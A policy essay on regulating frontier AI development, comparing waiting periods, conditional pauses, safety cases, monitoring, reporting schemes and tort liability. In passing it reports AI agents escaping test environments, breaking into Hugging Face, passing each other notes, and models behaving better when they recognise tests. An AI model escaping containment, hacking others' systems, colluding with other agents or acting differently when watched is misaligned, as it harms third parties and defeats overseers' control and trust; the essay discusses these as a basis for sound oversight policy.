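The US government's main response to the summer's break-ins was a one-page White House accord, not a precautionary rule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation.

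Voluntary schemes let a company decide which tests to take. Earlier that month, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. Anthropic's chief executive had called for compulsory tests three months before.

**Government tests before release.** Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company's president, Brad Smith, wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027, and that the government could halt or delay a release it judged too dangerous. Smaller models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, would be exempt.

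In June, Amodei suggested a similar system based on aircraft regulation. Qualified outsiders would test models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model only over those four risks.

The exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify on precautionary grounds, because a developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Tests before release would also have missed OpenAI's research model. Amodei's November proposals would close that gap. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, they would require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and let testers block training as well as release.

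**Limits on named capabilities.** According to Mills, Microsoft would keep AI built to break encryption out of private hands. It also wants stricter limits on AI research as the AI works more independently, and a law giving government advance authority to restrict a developer's access to computing power. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, lists legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities as the first of the plan's five steps. Microsoft is more tentative in its own summary, where it asks for a "conversation" about whether to put some capabilities off-limits.

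Legislators can ban a capability without estimating how likely anyone is to misuse it. But developers of general-purpose models don't choose capabilities one at a time. A model that gets much better at mathematics might also get better at breaking codes, and its developer would find out only afterwards. So the ban would work only if developers also had to test for the capability during training and stop training if they found it.

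**Slowing the frontier.** In September, Amodei proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He says the plan would pace AI development, not halt it. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly behaved agents might do if they were more capable.

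White reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, though Hassabis thought parts of it needed more work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent evaluators but stressed that AI's benefits should be spread widely. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to Parekh. China's foreign ministry accused the Americans of "fearmongering" and said it had no plans to slow down.

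In November, Amodei added a waiting period to his plan. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

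In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations will take AI beyond human control, in which case the waits would delay that by only 84 days.

Amodei's proposal for the law looks much better by the same arithmetic. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, and Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. But both totals are too high, because a company can keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

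One precautionary rule would be a **conditional pause**. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits for training above a set amount of computing power. An international network of government safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei's final principle for legislation has a similar effect at the national level. As Parekh describes it, models that crossed a capability threshold could not be trained or used unless safety and security had improved to match.

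The condition is a big improvement on the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute and thousands of signatories asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause never happened, but it would have ended after six months regardless of what researchers had learned. The biologists who put off gene-splicing experiments in 1974 at least planned a conference to decide what to do next.

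Häggström wants the leading companies to stop now, whatever their competitors do, a position known as SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have answered him.

**A ban on superintelligence.** In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories would lift the ban only if there was broad scientific consensus that such AI can be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

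Nobody can tell from a half-trained model whether it will become superintelligent, so a workable ban has to restrict training inputs such as computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt, drafted a treaty in 2025 that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the treaty would ban new models far weaker than those already on sale.

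| Rule | Main proposer | What triggers it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release | Microsoft; Amodei | A model at the frontier, or above a computing threshold | A satisfactory test result |
| Limits on named capabilities | Microsoft | A listed ability, or AI research with too little human control | A change in the law, or more human control |
| Waiting period | Amodei | A significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
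| Conditional pause | Scholefield, Martin and Barten | An audit that finds unacceptable risk | An audit that finds the risk acceptable |
| Ban on superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Nothing further; it applies at once | Scientific consensus on safety and public support |

### Precaution also has victims

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution is incoherent. An activity and a ban on it both carry risks, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid both. For example, Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Electricity became more expensive, so people used less heating. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that the resulting deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident.

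Delaying AI could also cause deaths. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would eventually prevent 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a rule that delayed this by six months would mean that about 300,000 people died who might have lived.

Those deaths would be terrible, but they can be compared with the danger. More than 8 billion people are alive, so if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 27,000, it would save more lives on average than it lost. The 1% is invented, and nobody can measure a change of 1 in 27,000. Still, the comparison shows that when everyone could die, the deaths caused by a delay aren't enough by themselves to decide against it.

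Sunstein himself accepts precautions against catastrophes whose probability is unknown, provided they don't require giving up too much. His objection applies much more strongly to a broad ban than to a 90-day wait, during which doctors and drug researchers could keep using the new model. Rules delay the fewest benefits when they restrict building more capable models but leave existing ones in use.

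### Handing over the lead

Maximin favours restriction only if the worst outcome of restricting is better than the worst outcome of going ahead. For someone who thinks a less careful developer would replace any developer that was restricted, the worst outcome is a catastrophe either way, so maximin no longer favours restriction.

How serious this is depends on the length of the delay. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are within a few months of each other and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. The year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down.

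Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants to pair these with tighter export controls on advanced chips. This could allow delays of a few months. For anything longer, China would have to want a slowdown for its own reasons, and there are hints that it might. White reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has described AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party, and Amodei notes that the two countries have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

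A law would largely solve the problem between American companies by binding them all at once. It would also answer Karpf (2026), who objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A market leader has an obvious interest in everyone keeping their current positions. This is a good reason for government to set the limit on the pace of development, but a weak argument against having a limit at all.

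### What counts as self-improvement?

Several of these proposals would restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that a law could define this. He asks whether it includes an engineer using a coding assistant to tidy up training code, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results.

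Amodei concedes that self-improvement is a spectrum. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, but no model yet builds its own successor without human involvement. He proposed the waiting period partly because it doesn't require saying where on this spectrum the danger starts. The rule depends on how long a company has had a model, and allows any use once the waiting period ends.

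This helps, but someone must still decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last one, and which work improves future capabilities. Anthropic's own 14-day wait allows safety and security research, and a method that makes a model more reliable can easily make it more useful too. A rule about access would be easier to check. It could bar a new model, during the wait, from connecting to the code, data and computers that the company uses to train its successor. An inspector could verify that from access records without judging anyone's purpose.

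Lorica is more sympathetic to requiring a company to evaluate a model before using it to develop the next, and calls short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. He is sceptical of proposals for three to nine months of public use first, because customers' experience may not show what a model would do with access to a company's research tools. This approach would also expose the public to a model before the company knew whether it was safe to use in-house.

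### How plausible must a harm be?

Precaution still requires some risk assessment, though its supporters sometimes present it as a way around it. It avoids the hardest step, putting a probability on a catastrophe, but someone still has to decide which catastrophes to take seriously, because people can imagine one for almost any activity. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, critics feared that it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. A strict follower of maximin would have left it switched off. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as powerful for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

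A European court made a similar distinction in 2002, when Pfizer challenged a ban on feeding one of its antibiotics to farm animals. Regulators feared that the drug would breed resistant bacteria that could infect people, but the science was incomplete. The court upheld the ban, ruling that officials could act before the danger was certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk.

The risk of agents escaping from tests would meet that standard, because agents have already done so at several companies. Amodei's larger fear is that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. This forecast might be wrong, but it draws on behaviour that investigators have documented and a rise in hacking skill that developers have measured. The case for extinction depends on more steps that nobody has observed. A regulator could reasonably require strict isolation of test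 environments based on the evidence of escapes and hacking skill, and still want more evidence before banning a whole line of research.

Someone also has to decide when a pause can end, as with the 1974 moratorium. An agency has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, using the same imperfect tests that made it cautious. A waiting period is easier to end because it expires automatically, but it may expire before anyone has found the fault in the model.

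## What would process-based rules for AI development look like?

Process-based rules let AI development go ahead and prescribe how a company plans, contains, tests, records and reviews the work, whatever outcome anyone expects. A precautionary rule, by contrast, can stop work only once someone has decided which harms are plausible. Surgical teams follow a process-based rule when they count the swabs before closing a wound, which doesn't require them to predict which patient would otherwise have one left inside.

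### Rules on equipment, results and management

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguish three ways for a government to regulate a firm. A technology-based rule tells the firm what equipment or method to use, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum amount of smoke, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule makes the firm study its own operations and plan how to control the hazards it finds. The firm must usually also follow the plan and keep records. Seafood processors, for example, have to identify each step at which food could become contaminated, set a limit for it, such as a cooking temperature, and log the readings.

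Coglianese and Lazer think the choice depends on how easily the regulator can measure results and how much the firms resemble each other. If results are easy to measure, the regulator should require a particular result. If results are hard to measure but the firms are much alike, it can prescribe equipment that suits them all. If results are hard to measure and the firms differ, the regulator knows too little to do either, so Coglianese and Lazer recommend making firms plan, because each firm understands its own plant better than an inspector does.

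Results are hard to measure in AI development, since there is no instrument for measuring how likely a training run is to produce a model that breaks out. It is less clear that the firms differ much. The few frontier developers use similar chips and training methods, so some equipment rules would suit all of them, such as a ban on connecting test environments to the internet. But developers change their methods every few months, so most detailed equipment rules would soon be out of date. A sensible law would set a few fixed requirements, such as isolating test environments, and leave the rest to plans that someone outside the company can inspect.

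Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that a firm that understands its hazards better than the regulator may also have little reason to fix them. Food companies lose customers if their products make people sick. An AI company also doesn't want its agents to attack strangers, but it has a competing incentive to finish its next model before its competitors do.

### What happened when governments tried it

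The best evidence comes from American factories. By the late 1990s, 14 states had laws requiring plants that used toxic chemicals to plan how to use or release less of them. Massachusetts made plants write a plan and have a certified planner approve it, but did not make them carry it out. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear followed just over 31,000 plants nationwide. She compared changes in releases at plants covered by these laws with those at plants elsewhere, so that national trends would not distort the result.

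Covered plants cut their reported releases by roughly 30% more than other plants did, a large effect for a law that mostly required planning. The effect lasted only about six years, perhaps because plants had found the cheap improvements by then, or because staff had begun copying the previous plan.

But the plants reported their own releases, and only had to report chemicals they used in large enough amounts. A plant could therefore seem to have eliminated a chemical when its use had only dropped below the reporting limit. In a later study, Bennear estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. The 30% figure may be too high for the same reason.

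Offshore oil is a closer match for AI because the main concern in both is a rare disaster. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988, Britain required every offshore operator to write a safety case, a document in which the operator identifies an installation's major hazards and argues that they are under control. The operator may not run the installation until the regulator accepts the safety case.

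No British installation has had a disaster on that scale since the 1992 rules. But by the 3/n formula for clean test results, 34 years without a disaster show only that the rate is probably below one every 11 years. Piper Alpha was the only such disaster in the first two decades of British offshore oil, so the record is consistent with the rules having had no effect.

Oil and gas leaks happen often enough to count. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recorded 61 major or significant leaks in 2008–09, the lowest figure until then, and 85 the following year. It had also inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found that many operators were not properly maintaining safety-critical equipment, even though it had accepted all their safety cases. Safety cases probably help, but the evidence for them is weaker than their reputation suggests.

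### Containing and recording

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that oversight should cover all of development, because even storing a powerful model could be an unacceptable risk if someone might steal it. Several procedures people have proposed since would work without a forecast of what the model can do.

Containment is the simplest measure, because it works whatever the agents inside try. A company isolates the test environment, secures the file that contains the model, and gives each agent only the permissions its task needs. It can check the containment by paying hackers to look for a way out beforehand.

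Records are useful because investigators can search them later for things nobody knew to look for at the time. Companies can also have software monitor agents as they work. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* warns that companies largely don't do this, even though they use their own models for jobs such as writing security-critical code. OpenAI did set up monitoring for its Astra model in August 2026.

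Monitoring produces a lot of false alarms. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a week and misbehave in 100 of them. A monitor that catches all 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest would raise about 1,100 alarms, of which only one in 11 would be real. Staff who have dismissed ten alarms in a row will tend to dismiss the next one. So the procedure also has to specify which alarms stop the work automatically and who may restart it. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the 27 June alarm but then let the test continue.

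### Reporting

Aviation has the best-known scheme for reporting near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and mechanics, and removed their names before sharing the lessons. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA doesn't regulate aviation, so people worry less about reporting their mistakes to it. A similar scheme for AI would have to take reports from a researcher who found agents passing each other notes, as well as from a company whose agents had already broken into something.

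Regular reports on internal use would cover the periods when nothing has gone wrong. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a template meant to satisfy the Californian, New York and EU rules. The template covers misbehaviour by models and misuse by employees, and sorts the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

A model's means are its abilities, which the company measures with tests. Evidence of motive comes from traps that tempt the model to misbehave, records of past cheating and study of its inner workings. Opportunity depends on what the model is allowed to do, who is watching it and whether the controls on it have held up under testing.

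Opportunity is the most useful heading for a regulator that distrusts forecasts, because a company can look up how many agents have access to its training code, and an auditor can check the number. Abilities are hard to measure, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test meant to catch it misbehaving.

Delaney and colleagues want a company to report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This is better than relying on a quarterly schedule, under which a company that reports on 31 March and starts using a much stronger model on 1 April could wait three months to mention it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before the company announced it. The template would also put details of defences against dishonest employees in a confidential annex, since publishing them would help those employees.

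*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Companies would describe past work, such as how much of their training code AI wrote or how many experiments it ran. Without shared definitions, each company would define these figures in whatever way suited it. A disclosure law could make it routine for companies to disclose the kind of unpublished figures that Anthropic showed METR.

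### People on the inside

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and see much of what its employees see. Amodei proposed them in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access", as White reports. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some.

American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since the late 1970s. They walk around, attend meetings and notice things that nobody thought to report. An evaluator with that kind of access at OpenAI might have connected the agents' message board with the outage in July, although one person in a company of thousands might also have missed both.

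The nuclear inspectors work for the regulator, whereas the AI companies have invited their evaluators in. A company can withdraw its invitation, and it may control what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. A law could let evaluators send anything they see to a government agency, even if they have to leave commercial secrets out of what they publish.

When other safeguards fail, an employee may have to speak up. In October, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told members of the British Parliament that they had left over safety concerns. UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how four companies, including those two, answered questions straight afterwards. California's law protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who isn't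 on a safety team could well be the first to spot something odd in a training run, but may not be covered.

### Ten gaps in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the world's leading government teams for testing AI, but Britain has no law on frontier AI for it to enforce. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps. The Institute can't insist on seeing a model, and nobody independently verifies companies' claims about safety. Controls on training, containment and internal use are insufficient. Companies don't have to prove safety before release or report incidents, and whistleblowers lack protection. Safeguards are too weak for releases that a company can't reverse, such as publishing a model as a file. Nobody has the power to halt deployment, victims don't have adequate ways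 to get compensation, and the government hasn't defined which harms and risks are acceptable.

Filling most of these gaps requires a procedure. The committee also suggests a broader statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside rules for known risks, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

A general duty has an advantage over a list of procedures because it also covers harms that nobody has listed. Britain already places a similar duty on employers, who since 1974 have had to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer who is prosecuted has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The offshore rules rest on the same law. If Parliament copied this wording for AI, a developer would have to show that it had done what a careful company would do, whether or not it could have predicted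 the result.

A duty to prevent harm has the drawback of being vague. Factory owners can consult decades of guidance and court cases on what is reasonable, but AI developers would have almost none. The duty would therefore be easier to follow if it came with specific rules on containment and testing. The committee says that no single approach is enough. Companies in the United States and China also build most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British inspectors, so Britain could probably enforce the duty against them only by making it a condition of selling in Britain. That would miss models that never go on sale.

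### A model waits its turn

The most mechanical of the proposals is a fixed waiting period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company register each new model with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using it internally for anything other than safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

Suppose a company saves a checkpoint of a powerful new model on 1 March. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters, and sends it to the auditor. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint, so the auditor can later check which model the company is using without holding a copy of it. The company must wait ten days, until 11 March, before using the model to write code for other projects, but staff may test it and continue training it in the meantime.

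If the tests reveal a fault and the company retrains the model, the new version gets a new fingerprint and must wait another ten days. This could tempt a company to leave a small fault unfixed. The company can limit the delay by registering checkpoints throughout training, so that one is usually close to the end of its wait. In an emergency, such as an attack that only the new model can stop, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for that purpose alone.

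With a 90-day wait, the model would start work on 30 May. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter rule, under which companies could do AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. That would keep this model out of research until 1 December. If the company finished a new model every four months, it would by then have two newer ones that it couldn't use for research either.

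The drawback is easiest to see by comparing the best model a company has with the best one its researchers may use. The table is based on the assumption that a new model arrives every 120 days and can complete tasks twice as long as the previous model could.

| Wait | Share of the time the newest model is off limits | Average age of the model that researchers use | Its ability compared with no wait |
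|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60 days | 100% |
| 10 days | 8% | 70 days | 94% |
| 14 days | 12% | 74 days | 92% |
| 60 days | 50% | 120 days | 71% |
| 90 days | 75% | 150 days | 59% |
| 9 months | 100% | 330 days | 21% |

A ten-day wait would slow research very little. Even the 90-day version would leave researchers with more than half the ability they would otherwise have had, and customers would not have to wait, since the rule covers internal use. But the nine-month lag would slow research a great deal if AI is doing much of that research.

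For the same reason, short waits don't slow AI down much. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested Amodei's proposal using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days, because research continued with a slightly older AI model. These figures depend on a speculative model, but the reasoning is hard to fault. Gaining the extra year or two that Amodei mentions would require a much longer wait or additional limits. Anthropic's wait could grow over time, though the company has promised only 14 days.

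The better argument for a wait is that it gives testers time, and by that standard ten days is too short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice as saying that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation. A 28-day wait would keep the newest model off limits for 23% of a four-month cycle, which seems justified by the time it gives testers to finish.

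However, no waiting period of this kind would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's agents were in training and testing, which the rule allows during the wait. A company that bars internal use of a model for 90 days but tests it in a poorly contained environment protects its own code better than other people's, so the wait is useful only in combination with containment.

Rules that delay a model's public release can increase risk unless they also delay its development and internal use, as *Beware delaying public deployment* argues. Otherwise the company keeps working with a model that outsiders can't examine, and its private lead grows. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton would let companies do research only with models they have already released. That would make progress more visible, but it would also give companies a reason to release a model they have doubts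 about early so that their own researchers could use it.

### Which comes first, the evidence or the rule?

Many politicians and researchers want proof of harm before governments regulate AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier Californian AI bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to requiring proof first because they think it makes the evidence harder to get.

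Companies hold most of the evidence and choose what to publish. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, the chatbot sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure, so subtle harms get less attention than obvious ones. And a clean record proves little about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded, and engineers had discounted the warnings partly because of those successes.

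Casper and colleagues add that industries have used this argument before. In 1965, a doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". If lawmakers wait for evidence before acting, a company that profits from the delay has no reason to look for that evidence.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" concludes that the first rules should produce evidence, and it lists 15 ways for governments to do this. It distinguishes rules on what developers may build from rules on how they work and what they disclose. It makes sense to require less proof of danger before adopting the second type. If the danger turns out not to exist, a reporting duty will have wasted some staff time, while a ban might have done much more harm.

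The tobacco comparison is a little unfair to some of Casper and colleagues' opponents. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani and 16 co-authors, 2024), one of the main targets, also calls for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry, but it doesn't say what regulators should do to bring these about. The disagreement is therefore about whether such measures should be compulsory. The events of summer 2026 support Casper and colleagues' side, since OpenAI published its investigation without being required to.

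California's SB 53 follows similar thinking. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Acting early could entrench bad rules, and acting late could leave people exposed. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies some power to check it. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

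### Paper safety

One objection is that companies will produce documents without improving safety, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the company had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming the document a "risk case", so that its writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove safety.

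A related objection is that companies judge their own safety work. Delaney and colleagues note that the laws in California and New York make companies follow their own safety plans but set no minimum standard for those plans. The usual remedy is an outside auditor, but the Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which signed off the work when it should not have. An auditor who only reads a report cannot judge the work behind it.

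Regulators can reduce both problems by choosing duties that someone can test directly, without relying on how well the company writes. An inspector could arrive unannounced and try to get a message out of a sealed test environment, or set off a fake alarm and time how long staff take to stop the run. The auditor in the waiting-period proposal could compare fingerprints. Bennear's six-year limit suggests that regulators should also change the exercise from time to time, before people start doing it by rote.

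### Who has to follow the rules?

Process rules still require some judgment of risk, because few people would want to impose embedded evaluators on a student training a small model on a laptop. *Trust but Verify* treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of California's main open decisions. The waiting-period proposal covers a family of models once any checkpoint exceeds a minimum level of ability and is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. The developer first judges whether a model meets this test, and faces a penalty if that judgment later proves wrong. This brings back the problems of measuring capability and gives developers a new incentive not to measure it too carefully.

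Deciding which developers should keep good records takes much less knowledge than deciding which should stop. A rough ranking by computing power, spending or tested ability is good enough for the first decision. If the threshold is slightly wrong, a harmless company loses ten days and writes some unnecessary reports. Leaving out a dangerous developer is a more serious mistake, because even strict containment rules have no effect on a laboratory that doesn't have to follow them.

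Procedures also don't determine how much risk is acceptable. A company could contain its models, log every action, cooperate with evaluators and report each near miss on time, and still find that its agents try to escape in one test out of 50. Someone would then have to decide whether the next training run should go ahead. The Commons committee thinks the government should make that decision and answer to Parliament for it, and it put the lack of a definition of acceptable risk first on its list of gaps.

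## Could liability, rules on use and social resilience make rules on development unnecessary?

Some people would leave AI development unregulated and deal with harm where it appears, instead of having anyone decide in advance how much risk a training run may carry. Courts would make companies pay for damage, regulators would set rules for the hospitals and banks that use AI, and society would get better at withstanding attacks and accidents.

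Western governments have usually let a technology develop before regulating it, according to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023), which describes nuclear technology and human cloning as exceptions. In Europe, for example, a website that hosts other people's posts has generally been liable for illegal ones only after learning about them. This approach suits an unpredictable technology because a court can establish what a model did without having to forecast what it will do.

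### Negligence and strict liability

For most accidents, the person who caused the harm pays only if they were negligent, meaning they took less care than they should have. How much care they should have taken depends partly on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm. Courts apply strict liability, which makes people pay however careful they were, mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

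The economist Steven Shavell compares the two rules by adding up the costs of an accident and of preventing it. In Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × h

Here x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm. Suppose an escape from a test environment would do $1 billion of harm.

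| Spending on care | Chance of an escape | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | $30 million | $30 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $20 million |
| $20 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $25 million |

The best choice is to spend $10 million. A strictly liable company bears the whole total, so it spends $10 million. Under negligence it spends the same amount, because that is enough to avoid liability. But a court can set this standard only if it knows the figures in the table, whereas under strict liability it needs to know only how much harm the company caused. Strict liability leaves the company to estimate the other figures, which it can usually do better than a court.

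Negligence and strict liability differ more when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Under negligence, the victims then bear the loss. Strict liability can shift it to developers, which gives them a reason to look for dangers that nobody has identified. But strict liability doesn't cover every harm. In 1954 the Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply it when a company's blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing their young, because this was not the kind of harm that makes blasting hazardous. Courts might also refuse to apply it to a sufficiently strange AI accident.

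A negligence rule also does little to discourage the activity itself. A careful company in the example pays nothing for the remaining 1% chance of an escape, so it will run a test worth $15 million to it even though the total cost is $20 million. Shavell notes that the same problem affects anything hard to write into a standard of care, including research and development.

Legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, favours strict liability because negligence would require developers only to follow well-established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence because it takes more account of AI's benefits to people other than its developer. Weil would rather subsidise those benefits than let developers pass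 their risks on to others.

According to Ramakrishnan's summary in The ALI Adviser, only negligence is broad enough to cover internal use, poor security and the release of open models. He would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Hugging Face could then sue over the break-in without reconstructing OpenAI's decisions about testing.

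### Standards without a statute

Supporters of free development can also argue that courts will enforce good procedures even if legislators don't. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry legal weight. American courts judge a company by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than what is common. In 1932, for example, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

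This gives developers a reason to follow a good voluntary standard, but a court ruling can come years after the harm. The barges sank in 1928, four years before that ruling. A developer deciding today how well to isolate a test environment can't use guidance from a ruling made in 2030.

### Dividing the bill

When a developer's model causes harm while another company is using it, a court has to decide which of them pays. Kretschmer and his co-authors propose a "liability matrix" for making that decision.

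| What went wrong with the data | System deployed once | System that keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside circumstances changed | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| Someone manipulated the system | Deployer pays | Both pay |

Suppose a car park uses AI to read number plates. If the country changes its plates, the developer should supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park bears the loss. With a chatbot that learns from its users, the developer and the company that deploys it can both act against manipulation, so both should be liable. Both should also have to correct unlawful results quickly.

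This is a sensible division for everyday harms, and it gives companies an incentive to understand their data. But it barely addresses development, when the developer may be the only company involved. A duty to correct mistakes also does little good if the first mistake is a catastrophe. Kretschmer and colleagues themselves accept that society may want to prohibit some AI systems in advance.

### When is liability enough?

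*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bases the choice between the two on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the full harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

One argument for liability is that AI developers know much more about their models than any regulator does. Liability is probably also cheaper to administer than regulation. By some estimates, lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, but courts only have to act after an accident, whereas inspectors also have to visit companies that never have one.

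Liability deters developers less if they might escape a lawsuit. Victims may not know whose model harmed them, especially if a thief was running it. Courts could offset this by raising damages. If only one harmful incident in four led to a payment, damages of four times the harm would restore the right incentive. But higher damages don't help against a foreign developer with few assets in the victim's country, and Weil (2024) adds in *The limits of liability* that governments are often immune from such claims.

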